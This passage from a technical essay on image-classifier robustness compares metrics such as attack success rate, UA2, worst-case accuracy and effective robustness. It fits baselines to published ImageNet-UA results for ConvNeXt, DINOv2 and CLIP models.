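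The approximate ASR is one minus the ratio in the table, so it averages about 78% for the ConvNeXt and 75% for the ResNet-50. The approximation assumes that every image the model got wrong when clean stays wrong under attack. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 clean images right and still gets 300 of those right under attack, so its ASR is 62.5%. If it also gets 20 of the other 200 right under attack, its accuracy under attack is 32% and the approximate ASR is only 60%.

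*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) measured this error. Across 36 models and 19 attacks that do not use the model's gradients, the approximation was below the exact ASR by 3.09 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93. That average error is slightly larger than the gap between the ConvNeXt and the ResNet-50. The error should be smaller on ImageNet-UA, since PGD pushes every image away from the right label, including those the model already gets wrong.

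Even an exact ASR can mislead, because each model's ASR is based on a different set of images. In an invented example, model B gets 56 of 100 images right when they are clean and 14 right under attack. Model A gets the same 56 right when clean and the same 14 right under attack, plus another 31 hard images that it gets right only when clean. B's ASR is 75% and A's is 84%. A looks more fragile, but B does no better than A on any image, clean or attacked. A fairer comparison would use only the 56 images that both models get right when clean, and on those they tie.

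This problem may affect the ConvNeXt. It classifies 87.3% of clean images correctly, and the ones among these that the ResNet-50 gets wrong are probably, in many cases, hard images that an attack can easily make the ConvNeXt misclassify. Without results for individual images, we can't tell how much of the ResNet-50's lead comes from this.

In the extreme case, a network that guesses at random gets about 0.1% of ImageNet-1K right with or without an attack, so its ratio is a perfect 100%. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the same ratio and warns of this problem, so it compares only networks with similar clean accuracy. The ConvNeXt and the ResNet-50 are 31 points apart in clean accuracy, which is far too much to meet that condition.

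### Why the ratio is not a fitted prediction

Dividing by clean accuracy may look like a way of controlling for it, but it builds in a prediction that nobody has checked. One network has a higher ratio than another exactly when it beats this forecast:

predicted accuracy under attack = c × clean accuracy

Here c is the other network's ratio. With the ResNet-50 as the reference, c is 0.248 and the ConvNeXt's predicted UA2 is 21.6, which is 2.4 points above its actual UA2. The prediction is a straight line through zero whose slope comes from a single network.

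In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) instead fit a baseline to many ordinary models to predict robustness from clean accuracy. The baseline can be curved and does not have to pass through zero. They point out that clean accuracy is a confounder, meaning that it affects the result but is not what they want to measure.

On ImageNet-UA, accuracy under attack is clearly not proportional to clean accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues tested three sizes of the original ConvNeXt. From the smallest to the largest, clean accuracy rose from 82.1% to 84.3% and UA2 from 5.1% to 10.6%. If UA2 were proportional to clean accuracy, the largest would have reached only 5.2%. Judged by the ratio of UA2 to clean accuracy, the largest network is twice as robust as the smallest, at 12.6% against 6.2%. But if UA2 normally climbs this steeply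 among ordinary networks, neither is more robust than its clean accuracy predicts. Large pretrained models usually have high clean accuracy, so they would often get a better ratio just by following the trend.

The ratio can also rise because clean accuracy falls. When Kaufmann and colleagues raised the L2 limit in training from 3 to 5, the ResNet-50's UA2 rose from 12.2% to 13.9%, while its clean accuracy fell from 62.8% to 56.1%. The ratio rose from 19% to 25%, and about half of that increase came from the loss of clean accuracy.

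### Requiring an image to survive every attack

An average can hide a complete failure, such as the ConvNeXt's score of zero under JPEG. A worst-case score counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, so it measures robustness to an attacker who can try several methods and keep whichever works.

A worst-case score counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, so calculating it requires results for each image. For example, a model that scores 50% under blur and 50% under warping has a worst-case score of 50% if it gets the same images right both times, but zero if the images it gets right under blur are the ones it gets wrong under warping. Accuracies alone give only an upper limit, because the score can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any attack. Across the eight core attacks, that limit is 0.0% for the ConvNeXt,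 because of JPEG, and 0.3% for the ResNet-50, because of Kaleidoscope, so a worst-case version of UA2 would barely distinguish the two models.

Stimberg and colleagues use worst-case scoring, which counts an image as correct only if the model recognizes it under all three obfuscations kept out of training. The labels are 16 broad groups covering 207 ImageNet classes, and each group counts equally. A classifier that recognized every dog and nothing else would therefore score about 6%, compared with almost 53% without this weighting.

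Dai and colleagues criticize plain worst-case accuracy because one nearly unbeatable attack can push every model's score close to zero. The worst-case version of their competitiveness ratio takes the lowest value of acc(h, P) / acc*(P) instead of the average, and dividing by acc*(P) adjusts for how hard each attack is. Because it takes the minimum over attacks, not over images, it cannot detect when a model survives different attacks on different images.

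The allowance did not help much in their results. The best average CR among 16 CIFAR-10 defenses was 67.76, while the best worst-case CR was 3.30. The rankings also differed. The three defenses with the highest worst-case CR had clean accuracies of about 72%, while the three with the highest average CR had clean accuracies of 81% to 92%. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues added a million generated images to a small network's adversarial training. Its average CR improved, but its worst-case CR stayed about the same. More data may therefore improve one kind of score without improving the other.

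Worst-case scores are less affected when one attack's search misses an error, because another attack may still find it. UA2 counts a model's accuracy under each attack as measured, even if the search missed errors.

### Choosing a score

The best score depends on the question:

| Question | Score to use |
|---|---|
| Which classifier gets the most attacked images right, on average? | UA2 |
| How close does a classifier come to networks trained for each attack? | UAR for totals across strengths, CR to compare at each strength |
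| Does an adversarially trained network fail abruptly just outside its training? | Stability constant |
| How often does an attack turn a right answer into a wrong one? | Exact ASR, on images that all the compared models get right when clean |
| How well does a classifier hold up if the attacker can try everything? | Worst-case accuracy for each image |
| Is a classifier more robust than its clean accuracy predicts? | UA2 or accuracy under one attack, set against a fitted baseline |

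Clean accuracy raises UA2, which isn't a flaw for someone choosing a classifier to deploy, because an image misclassified without an attack is still an error. To answer the last question in the table, though, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack must stay separate until the comparison with the baseline, and both must come from the same task. For example, the 97.1% clean accuracy of the ResNeXt pretrained on a billion images was measured on 100 classes, so it can't be used as the clean accuracy for a test with 1,000 classes or with Stimberg and colleagues' 16 groups.

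## Computing what clean accuracy predicts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and introduced effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy under a given condition with the accuracy predicted from its clean accuracy by a line fitted to ordinary models. They were mainly interested in natural distribution shifts, where the test photographs are unaltered but were taken or collected differently from ImageNet's. The line fits many of these shifts well but fits optimized attacks much less well, so a new model's effective robustness to attacks depends heavily on which baseline models and axes are used.

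### From a scatter plot to a residual

The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose the baseline models. Taori and colleagues used 78 networks that had learned only from ImageNet-1K, without any technique meant to improve robustness.
2. Measure each baseline model's clean accuracy, x, and its accuracy under the shift or attack, y, on the same classes.
3. Put both accuracies on a logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and fit a straight line to the points by least squares.
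4. Read off the line's value at the new model's clean accuracy and convert it back to an ordinary accuracy. This is the prediction.
5. Subtract the prediction from the new model's actual accuracy under the shift or attack. The difference, or residual, is its effective robustness.

In symbols, if the line has slope w and intercept b:

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

ρ = y − β(x)

Here expit undoes the logit, β(x) is the predicted accuracy and ρ is the effective robustness.

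Suppose that ordinary models with 76% clean accuracy score 10% under some attack, and that the fitted slope is 2. The intercept is then −4.50. A new model has 81% clean accuracy, which is 1.45 on the logit scale. Its predicted accuracy under the attack is 2 × 1.45 − 4.50 = −1.60 on that scale, or 16.8%. If the model scores 20%, its effective robustness is +3.2 points.

The line is straight on logit axes but curved on ordinary ones. In the same example, going from 60% to 65% clean accuracy raises the prediction only from 2.4% to 3.7%, while going from 76% to 81% raises it by almost 7 points. Some curve is unavoidable, because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, as a straight line eventually would. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used the probit, a similar transformation based on the normal distribution, instead of the logit, and found that with either one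 the points fell much closer to a line than with raw accuracies.

A model with a positive residual is not necessarily better. Miller and colleagues point out that anyone can beat the line by mixing a model's predictions with random guesses. If we replaced the typical model's predictions above with random guesses on a randomly chosen half of the images, it would score about 38% on clean images and 5% under attack. The line predicts 0.4% at that clean accuracy, so the altered model has 4.6 points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change a technique makes to a model's accuracy under shift. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50.

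### Where the line holds

Taori and colleagues found that r², the share of the variation in transformed accuracy that the line accounts for, rounds to 1.00 for ImageNetV2, a new test set built by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. It was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles, and 0.83 for a small set of YouTube frames.

Because the fit is so tight, even small residuals are informative. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 points above its predicted accuracy, and several ResNeXts trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points above theirs, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images fell 0.23 points short. More training data often came with some effective robustness on this shift, but the gains were small and inconsistent.

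Miller and colleagues extended the result to more than 3,000 models and to other tasks, with an R² of 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the number of training images from the same source moved models along the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on satellite images were more accurate on both test sets but also stayed on the line. On photographs from wildlife cameras, however, pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

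Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, trace the linear relationship between clean and shifted accuracy to two conditions. First, a more accurate model gets nearly all the images right that a less accurate one does, plus some more. They checked every pair among 66 ImageNet models, and the share of images that only the less accurate model got right was always under 9%, and under 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. Second, the shift does not change the mix of images too much. Suppose three models get 60%, 70% and 80% right, each adding new images to those the previous one recognized. A drastic shift, unlike a mild one, could make the second model's extra images very common and the third's vanish, giving accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90%, which are far from linear in the original accuracies.

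The line also predicts poorly on some shifts that involve no attacker. Miller and colleagues tested networks that detect tumors in tissue images. Networks with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. The line's R² was only 0.44 on CIFAR-10 photographs with plain random noise, but 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. *Models Out of Line* (2022) compared many models and shifts and found that no single measure, including clean accuracy, predicted robustness across all of them.

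A high R² can also mislead, because two tight clusters of models give a high R² even if clean accuracy doesn't predict robustness within either cluster. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which covers tabular data, warns of broadly similar spurious predictions in models trained on uncurated text embeddings. It also compares models by F1 score, which gives rare classes more weight, because accuracy may not reflect shifts in how common each class is.

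### What changes under attack

Miller and colleagues state that robustness to L∞ attacks does not follow a linear trend with clean accuracy. Models with ordinary training have almost no robustness, whatever their clean accuracy, while adversarial training and several other methods provide a substantial amount. A plot of both kinds of model therefore shows a flat row of points near zero and a scatter of points above it.

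They also use a simple mathematical model to show why an attacker breaks the trend. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, and each classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift brings the centers of the clouds closer together by a factor α, changes their spread by a factor γ, and pushes the centers in some direction Δ. If Δ is random and d is large, Δ is almost at right angles to the direction that any given classifier relies on. The push then has hardly any effect, and every classifier obeys nearly the same rule:

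probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) · probit(clean accuracy)

Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, where a random direction typically overlaps with a given one by about 1/√100,000, or 0.3%. An attacker who knows the classifier can choose a direction that overlaps completely, so a push of the same size has about 300 times the effect. The accuracy a classifier loses then depends on its particular weaknesses, so two classifiers with equal clean accuracy can differ widely in their accuracy under attack. In this model, pretraining could help if the data contains information about Δ, because the classifier might learn to rely less on that direction and end up above the line.

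Mania and Sra's explanation does not cover optimized attacks either, because it assumes that all models face the same shifted images. A line is a more plausible fit for fixed images, such as Stimberg and colleagues' obfuscations.

Ordinary classifiers may still show a trend under attacks that leave them some accuracy. The ConvNeXt networks in the ImageNet-UA results are good candidates for a small fit of this kind. Even then, a model that gets nothing right cannot be plotted, because the logit of zero is minus infinity. Replacing the zero with a small number does not solve the problem, because the choice of number is arbitrary and can change the fitted slope a lot. On the logit scale, 0.1% is −6.9 and 0.001% is −11.5.

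ImageNet-A shows the problem with fitting a baseline to models that score near chance. It contains only natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet scored about 0.5% on ImageNet-A, which is close to chance. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional point of clean accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so they had to fit separate lines to the two groups. A line fitted only to the weaker models would make every stronger model look exceptionally robust, which also happens when an attack is too strong.

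The axes matter most when the baseline models score just above the floor and the new model is more accurate than any of them. Suppose ordinary models score 1% under attack at 70% clean accuracy and 5% at 80%. A pretrained model with 87% clean accuracy scores 18%. The same two baseline points give three different verdicts:

| Axes | Predicted accuracy under attack | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
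| Raw accuracy | 7.8% | +10.2 |
| Probit | 15.1% | +2.9 |
| Logit | 20.3% | −2.3 |

Two baseline points are not enough to show which axes are right. With many baseline models, one could see which axes give the straightest line, but only over the range those models cover.

Adding adversarially trained networks to the baseline would raise its accuracy under attack above near zero, but it would also change what the baseline measures, because the training that makes these networks robust lowers their clean accuracy. They can follow a different trend even without an attack. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) covers 20 adversarially trained ResNets. Their accuracy on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions fell in line with their clean accuracy, but their accuracy on ObjectNet fell further than a linear relation implied.

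### Two correlations from different models

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which safety benchmarks merely measure general ability, since a developer could present an ordinary improvement on those benchmarks as progress on safety. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the measure of general ability. They ranked models by that accuracy and by each robustness score, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is reversed. The correlation was 97.9% for ImageNet-A and −41.8% for PGD with an ε of 8/255.

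The two correlations come from different sets of models. For ImageNet-A, Ren and colleagues used 63 standard models, including one CLIP model, two DINOv2 models and many networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. For PGD, they used 64 models, none of them CLIP or DINOv2. All but a plain ResNet-50 were adversarially trained, and 51 are versions of four ResNet designs trained against distortions that range from almost invisible to very strong.

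Training against stronger distortions usually makes a network more robust to PGD and less accurate on clean images. That alone can produce a negative correlation, as in this invented example:

| Network | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Weak | 75% | 15% |
| Small | Weak | 70% | 10% |
| Large | Strong | 55% | 35% |
| Small | Strong | 50% | 30% |

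Across the four networks, clean accuracy and robustness have a Spearman correlation of −0.6. But at each of the two training strengths, the network with higher clean accuracy is also more robust.

The −41.8% is good evidence that high clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness to PGD, and that a benchmark with optimized attacks can measure something different from ImageNet accuracy. It does not show whether large-scale pretraining gives more robustness than clean accuracy predicts, because the models differ mainly in their adversarial training. Testing the 63 standard models under PGD would be more relevant, but most of them would probably score close to zero at 8/255, so telling them apart would require a weaker attack.

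Rank correlations also can't measure effective robustness, because they depend only on the order of the models. A single model could beat its prediction by 20 points without changing the correlation much, so the 97.9% rank correlation for ImageNet-A does not show that CLIP has no effective robustness on that test set.

### CLIP with one predictor and with two

Zero-shot CLIP is far more accurate under natural distribution shifts than its ImageNet accuracy predicts. CLIP's developers compared it with ImageNet-trained models on seven such test sets and found that the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift was up to 75% smaller for CLIP.

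Fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features removed most of this advantage. It raised clean accuracy by nine points but slightly lowered average accuracy across the seven shifts. The pretrained network was the same in both tests, but the higher clean accuracy raised the accuracy predicted under shift.

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue that ImageNet accuracy is the wrong predictor for a model that did not learn from ImageNet. They trained CLIP models on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned photographs, and compared them with models trained on ImageNet. When they predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 from ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models appeared more robust, but when they predicted it from accuracy on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models did. Each group had lower clean accuracy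 on images from the other group's training source, which lowered its predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy and made it look more robust.

Their solution is to use both clean accuracies, x₁ on ImageNet and x₂ on images from the other training source:

β(x₁, x₂) = expit(w₁ · logit(x₁) + w₂ · logit(x₂) + b)

This fits a plane instead of a line. Captioned photographs have no class labels, so Shi and colleagues labeled the second test set automatically by matching captions to the names of ImageNet classes. They also needed models with many different combinations of the two accuracies. For a comparison with LAION, another collection of captioned web images, they trained or gathered 37 ImageNet models, 14 LAION models and 56 models trained on mixtures of the two, and fitted the plane to all 107. The table gives the average effective robustness of the 14 LAION models, in points.

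| Shifted test set | ImageNet accuracy only | Both clean accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | +4.24 | +1.77 |
| Average | +5.96 | 0.00 |

The average gain for YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. The predictions also became more accurate, with R² in the LAION comparison rising from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R and from 0.281 to 0.937 on ImageNet-Sketch.

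These averages overstate the case. The LAION models were among those used to fit the plane, and least squares tends to pull the residuals of the models it is fitted to towards zero. Accuracy on LAION images also partly indicates which models were trained on LAION, so the second predictor could absorb a real advantage of that training data along with the false one. The mixed models reduce this problem but do not remove it.

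Models left out of the fit give a better test. Shi and colleagues tried OpenCLIP models, open reproductions of CLIP, trained on LAION. The models' average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, so most of the apparent gain depends on the choice of predictor. On ImageNet-R, though, 7.49 of the original 39.80 points remained. Models that blend the weights of CLIP before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet kept 4.68 of 8.29 points on average. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the blended models because the training distribution of such a model is unclear.

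The second analysis gives a different explanation for the same CLIP accuracy on sketches. CLIP-style models do about as well on unusual pictures as their accuracy on ImageNet and on images like those they were trained on, taken together, would predict. This remains an extrapolation for OpenAI's original CLIP models, because the method requires knowing the training data, which OpenAI has not released.

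### A matched control for attacks

Shi and colleagues tested only natural shifts. Zero-shot CLIP could also appear more robust to attacks than its clean accuracy predicts, only because its ImageNet accuracy understates how well it recognizes the kinds of images it was trained on. A similar control for attacks would first need labeled clean images from each pretraining source, kept out of training and sorted into the same classes as the attacked images. These are easiest to get for ImageNet-21K, which already has labels. For LAION, the labels can come from captions. DINOv2's training images have neither labels nor captions, but its developers selected many of them for their similarity to ImageNet images, so ImageNet accuracy may already be a reasonable predictor for DINOv2.

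The control would also need dozens of baseline models trained on each source and on mixtures. None could be adversarially trained, and all would have to retain some accuracy under the attack. This would take a lot of computation. At the published settings, the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA take a total of 740 gradient steps per image, whereas an ordinary test needs one pass through the network. Running all eight on 107 models would take about 79,000 gradient steps per image. A first test could use a single attack and a few hundred images.

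For attacks such as Snow, accuracy under random settings of the effect might be worth adding as a third predictor. A model that does well under optimized snow only because it has seen many snowy photographs should also do well under random snow, so the fit could separate that familiarity from resistance to the optimization itself. However, random effects at low strength hardly reduce accuracy, so they would have to be strong enough for the third predictor to differ from clean accuracy.

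### A checklist for the fit

1. Baseline set. Name every baseline model and its training data. For a claim about pretraining scale, leave out models with large-scale pretraining or adversarial training, then repeat the fit with another defensible set. For CLIP, use the clean accuracy of the same classifier that faces the attack.

2. Axes. Plot the points before fitting anything, and look for a knee or separate clusters. Fit the line on logit and probit axes and report both residuals. If one is positive and the other negative, the data do not settle the question. Where most baseline models score zero, lower the strength of the attack instead of replacing the zeros with an invented number.

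3. Range of fit. Report the lowest and highest clean accuracy among the baseline models, and treat any prediction outside that range as a guess. Many pretrained models have clean accuracies of 85% or more, so the baseline needs models that reach this level without extra data. Masked autoencoders are useful here, since the ViT-Huge that He and colleagues trained reached 87.8% on ImageNet-1K images alone. With the slope of 2 from the first example, the predicted accuracy under attack would jump from 47% to 80% between 90% and 95% clean accuracy, which shows how quickly an extrapolated line can become implausible.

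4. Uncertainty. Three kinds of error affect a residual. The first comes from the number of test images: with 1,000 images, an accuracy of 20% has a 95% margin of about 2.5 points either way. The second comes from the choice of baseline models. Taori and colleagues estimated it by drawing 1,000 random resamples of their baseline models and refitting the line each time. Several sizes of one network are closely related, so a resample should keep or drop them together. The third is the ordinary scatter of individual models around the line. In Shi and colleagues' fits with one predictor, the residuals of ImageNet-trained models had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points on ImageNetV2 but more than 4 on ObjectNet. A gain of 3 points would be remarkable on ImageNetV2, while on ObjectNet many ordinary models differ from their predictions by that much.

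## What the ImageNet-UA results show

DINOv2 has the highest UA2 in Kaufmann and colleagues' main results, 27.7%, and is also among their most accurate models on clean images. But an adversarially trained Vision Transformer scores within two points of DINOv2's UA2, even though its clean accuracy is 9 points lower. At the bottom of the results, an ordinary ResNet-50 has almost the same clean accuracy as that Vision Transformer but a UA2 of 1.6%.

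### Scores by kind of training

The table gives clean accuracy, UA2 and accuracy under each core attack at medium strength, all in percent.

| | DINOv2 ViT-Large | ConvNeXt-V2-Huge | Swin-Base | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base with L∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.1 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
| UA2 | 27.7 | 17.7 | 15.2 | 1.6 | 25.8 |
| JPEG | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.6 |
| Elastic | 42.6 | 42.5 | 31.4 | 4.4 | 26.3 |
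| Wood | 39.7 | 21.2 | 24.6 | 6.3 | 47.2 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | 23.8 | 16.2 | 0.4 | 13.8 |
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 24.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Pixel | 17.2 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 0.3 | 11.9 |
| Snow | 14.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 27.1 |
| Gabor | 29.9 | 22.2 | 32.0 | 0.9 | 19.5 |

The comparison most favorable to large-scale pretraining is between DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2-Huge. Their clean accuracy is nearly the same, but DINOv2 scores 10 points higher on UA2. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, while the ConvNeXt used only ImageNet-1K. But the models also differ in architecture, size and training method, and PGD may have been less effective at finding adversarial examples for DINOv2. Under ordinary L∞ attacks, switching from PGD to the stronger AutoAttack cut DINOv2's accuracy from 15.3% to zero.

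Swin-Base would be a risky baseline because it may have been pretrained on ImageNet-22K. Kaufmann and colleagues label it an ImageNet-1K model, but its clean accuracy of 85.3% is almost the same as the 85.2% Swin's developers reported with ImageNet-22K pretraining, and well above the 83.5% they reported without it.

Adversarial training raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy. An ordinary ConvNeXt-Base has a clean accuracy of 83.8% and a UA2 of 9.7%, while one with L∞ training has 76.1% and 22.3%. The kind of adversarial training also affects UA2. A ResNet-50 trained under an L2 limit of 3 has a clean accuracy of 62.8% and a UA2 of 12.2%, while one trained under an L∞ limit of 4/255 has a slightly higher clean accuracy of 63.9% but a UA2 of only 7.9%.

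More data can help adversarial training. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, a network trained under an L∞ limit of 4/255 had a clean accuracy of 89.3% and a score of 37.3%. Another, trained under the same limit on a generated dataset 1,000 times larger, had a clean accuracy of 92.4% and a score of 51.5%. The score rose by 14.2 points and clean accuracy by only 3.1, but the larger dataset may not explain the whole gain, because the first network used a variant of adversarial training called TRADES and the second may not have. Neither result is strong evidence about DINOv2 or CLIP, which had no adversarial training.

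For the main results, Kaufmann and colleagues chose networks with good combinations of clean accuracy and UA2, then added several ResNet-50s for comparison. They also tested CLIP ViT-L/14. Because of this selection, a typical network with 86% clean accuracy might have a lower UA2 than those in the table.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. A short table near the beginning gives DINOv2 a UA2 of 27.2% and an accuracy of 27.7% under L∞ PGD. The main results give 27.7% and 15.3%, and the appendix repeats the 15.3%, so the short table is probably wrong. The short table also lists the perturbation limit used to train the L∞-trained ConvNeXt as 8/255, while the main results list it as 4/255.

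### Differences between attacks

DINOv2's lead over ConvNeXt-V2-Huge comes mostly from four attacks. It is ahead by 22 points under Kaleidoscope, 19 under Wood, 14 under JPEG and 14 under Snow. The two are level under Elastic, and DINOv2 is 6 points behind under Glitch. If DINOv2 were more resistant to unforeseen attacks in general, its lead should be more even across them.

The adversarially trained ViT-Base beats DINOv2 by 38 points under JPEG and by smaller margins under Wood and Snow, but loses on the other five attacks. It probably does well under JPEG because small changes to the numbers that encode a JPEG image become small changes spread over many pixels, much like the changes it was trained on. Without JPEG, ViT-Base's lead over ConvNeXt-V2-Huge would shrink from 8 points to 2, while DINOv2's lead over that model would remain above 9.

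Kaleidoscope is unusual because it greatly reduces accuracy even before PGD optimizes it. With random settings, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 6.3% of the Kaleidoscope images correctly, compared with about 74% for both Pixel and JPEG. A ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny classified 60.7% of the random Kaleidoscope images correctly. Much of the difference between these two networks is therefore in how well they classify pictures partly covered by polygons, which is closer to handling ordinary occlusion than to resisting an attack. The same ability may explain part of DINOv2's 46.2%, and a test with random polygons would show how much.

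### The claim about progress in computer vision

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that "computer vision progress has partially tracked unforeseen robustness". Their main evidence is that UA2 is higher for ConvNeXt-V2-Huge than for ResNet-50, which they attribute to almost a decade of advances in pretraining, hardware, data augmentation, architecture and regularization. By contrast, they say ordinary training has done little to improve robustness to L∞ attacks. In the main results, ResNet-50, Swin-Base and ConvNeXt-V2-Huge all score zero under L∞ PGD, although their UA2 ranges from 1.6% to 17.7%.

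The claim is reasonable, but it is about overall progress and doesn't separate robustness from clean accuracy. If clean accuracy predicted UA2, we would expect the two to rise together. To find out whether newer networks exceed that prediction, we need older networks that are accurate enough to serve as a baseline, and ResNet-50 is not accurate enough.

Data augmentation can also make the UA2 of ordinary networks differ by several points in ways that clean accuracy does not explain, without any additional images. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels, raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 2.5 points to 78.6% and its UA2 by 4.5 points to 6.1%. The original ConvNeXt-Tiny has a lower UA2, 5.1%, despite a higher clean accuracy of 82.1%.

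### A line through the original ConvNeXts

The two generations of ConvNeXt allow a more careful comparison because Kaufmann and colleagues tested each at three similar sizes. They did not fit a line to the scores, so the calculation below is new. It applies the method of Taori and colleagues to the published numbers.

| Size | V1 clean accuracy (%) | V1 UA2 (%) | V2 clean accuracy (%) | V2 UA2 (%) |
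|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, about 28 million parameters | 82.1 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 9.8 |
| Base, 89 million | 83.8 | 9.7 | 84.9 | 14.9 |
| Large, 198 million | 84.3 | 10.6 | 85.8 | 19.1 |

The three V1 networks are the baseline. They were trained only on ImageNet-1K, without adversarial training. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes them as versions of one design. Tiny has 18 blocks of layers, Base has 36 wider blocks, and Large has 36 blocks that are 50% wider than Base's.

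On raw axes, the least-squares line is:

predicted UA2 = 8.47 + 2.55 × (clean accuracy − 83.4)

The three V1 networks average 83.4% clean accuracy and 8.47% UA2. Each additional point of clean accuracy predicts about 2.55 more points of UA2. V2-Tiny's clean accuracy is 83.0%, which is 0.4 points below the V1 average, so its predicted UA2 is 8.47 − 2.55 × 0.4 = 7.4%. Its actual UA2 is 9.8%, a residual of +2.4 points.

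The logit version is:

logit(predicted UA2) = −2.429 + 5.20 × (logit(clean accuracy) − 1.616)

For V2-Tiny, this gives 7.0% and a residual of +2.8. The next table repeats the calculation for DINOv2 and the other V2 networks, including Huge and a version of Large also trained on ImageNet-22K. The last three columns show residuals in UA2 percentage points.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 (%) | Raw axes | Probit axes | Logit axes |
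|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2-Tiny | 83.0 | 9.8 | +2.4 | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| V2-Base | 84.9 | 14.9 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| V2-Large | 85.8 | 19.1 | +4.5 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| V2-Huge | 86.3 | 17.7 | +1.8 | −2.6 | −4.4 |
| V2-Large with ImageNet-22K | 87.3 | 19.2 | +0.8 | −7.6 | −11.7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-Large | 86.1 | 27.7 | +12.3 | +8.6 | +7.1 |

V2-Tiny is the only network whose clean accuracy lies within the baseline's range, and its residual barely depends on the axes. Its advantage is also visible without a fitted line, since it matches V1-Base on UA2 with less than a third of the parameters and slightly lower clean accuracy. The predictions for the other networks are extrapolations, and changing the axes reduces V2-Large's residual from +4.5 to +0.5 and moves the ImageNet-22K network from roughly on the line to almost 12 points below it.

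Any real gain from V1 to V2 can't be due to more data, because the V2 networks without ImageNet-22K were trained on the same ImageNet-1K images. The remaining differences are V2's masked pretraining and its new normalization layer. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that masked pretraining alone gave poor results and that the new layer was vital to the network's accuracy. The combination may also have raised UA2 beyond what clean accuracy predicts, but we can't tell from these scores how much each change contributed.

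### Why three baseline points are not enough

The raw line fits the three V1 networks closely, with an R² of 0.996 and no residual larger than 0.2 points. This is only weak evidence that ordinary networks scatter little around the line, because a line has two parameters and three points leave just one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter.

With so few data points, a standard 95% prediction interval multiplies the estimated error by 12.7, instead of the roughly 2 used when there are many. On raw axes, the interval is 4.1 points either way for V2-Tiny, 6.5 for V2-Large and 9.2 for the network with ImageNet-22K. All the V2 residuals are inside their intervals, so by this test none is distinguishable from ordinary scatter. DINOv2's residual of +12.3 is outside its interval of 7.0 points.

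Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the relation stays linear beyond the baseline. The V1 networks cover only 2.2 points of clean accuracy, from 82.1% to 84.3%, and the ImageNet-22K network is 3 points above the top of that range. The extrapolation is also unstable when a single baseline network is left out. Leaving out V1-Tiny changes the ImageNet-22K network's residual on logit axes from −11.7 to +0.6, while leaving out V1-Large instead changes it to −16.4.

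The raw line also fails at lower clean accuracy. It reaches zero at about 80% clean accuracy and predicts an impossible UA2 of −10% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The logit line predicts 0.8%, much closer to the actual 1.6%. This favors logit axes over the whole range, but it doesn't show that they are right above 85%, where the pretrained networks are.

Another defensible baseline adds three ResNet-50s: the ordinary one, the one with CutMix and one with MoEx, an augmentation that mixes statistics of the features of two images. None had extra data or adversarial training. MoEx reached 79.1% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 6.0%. With these six baseline networks, the residuals are:

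| Network | Raw axes | Logit axes |
|---|---|---|
| V2-Tiny | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| V2-Base | +4.6 | +2.9 |
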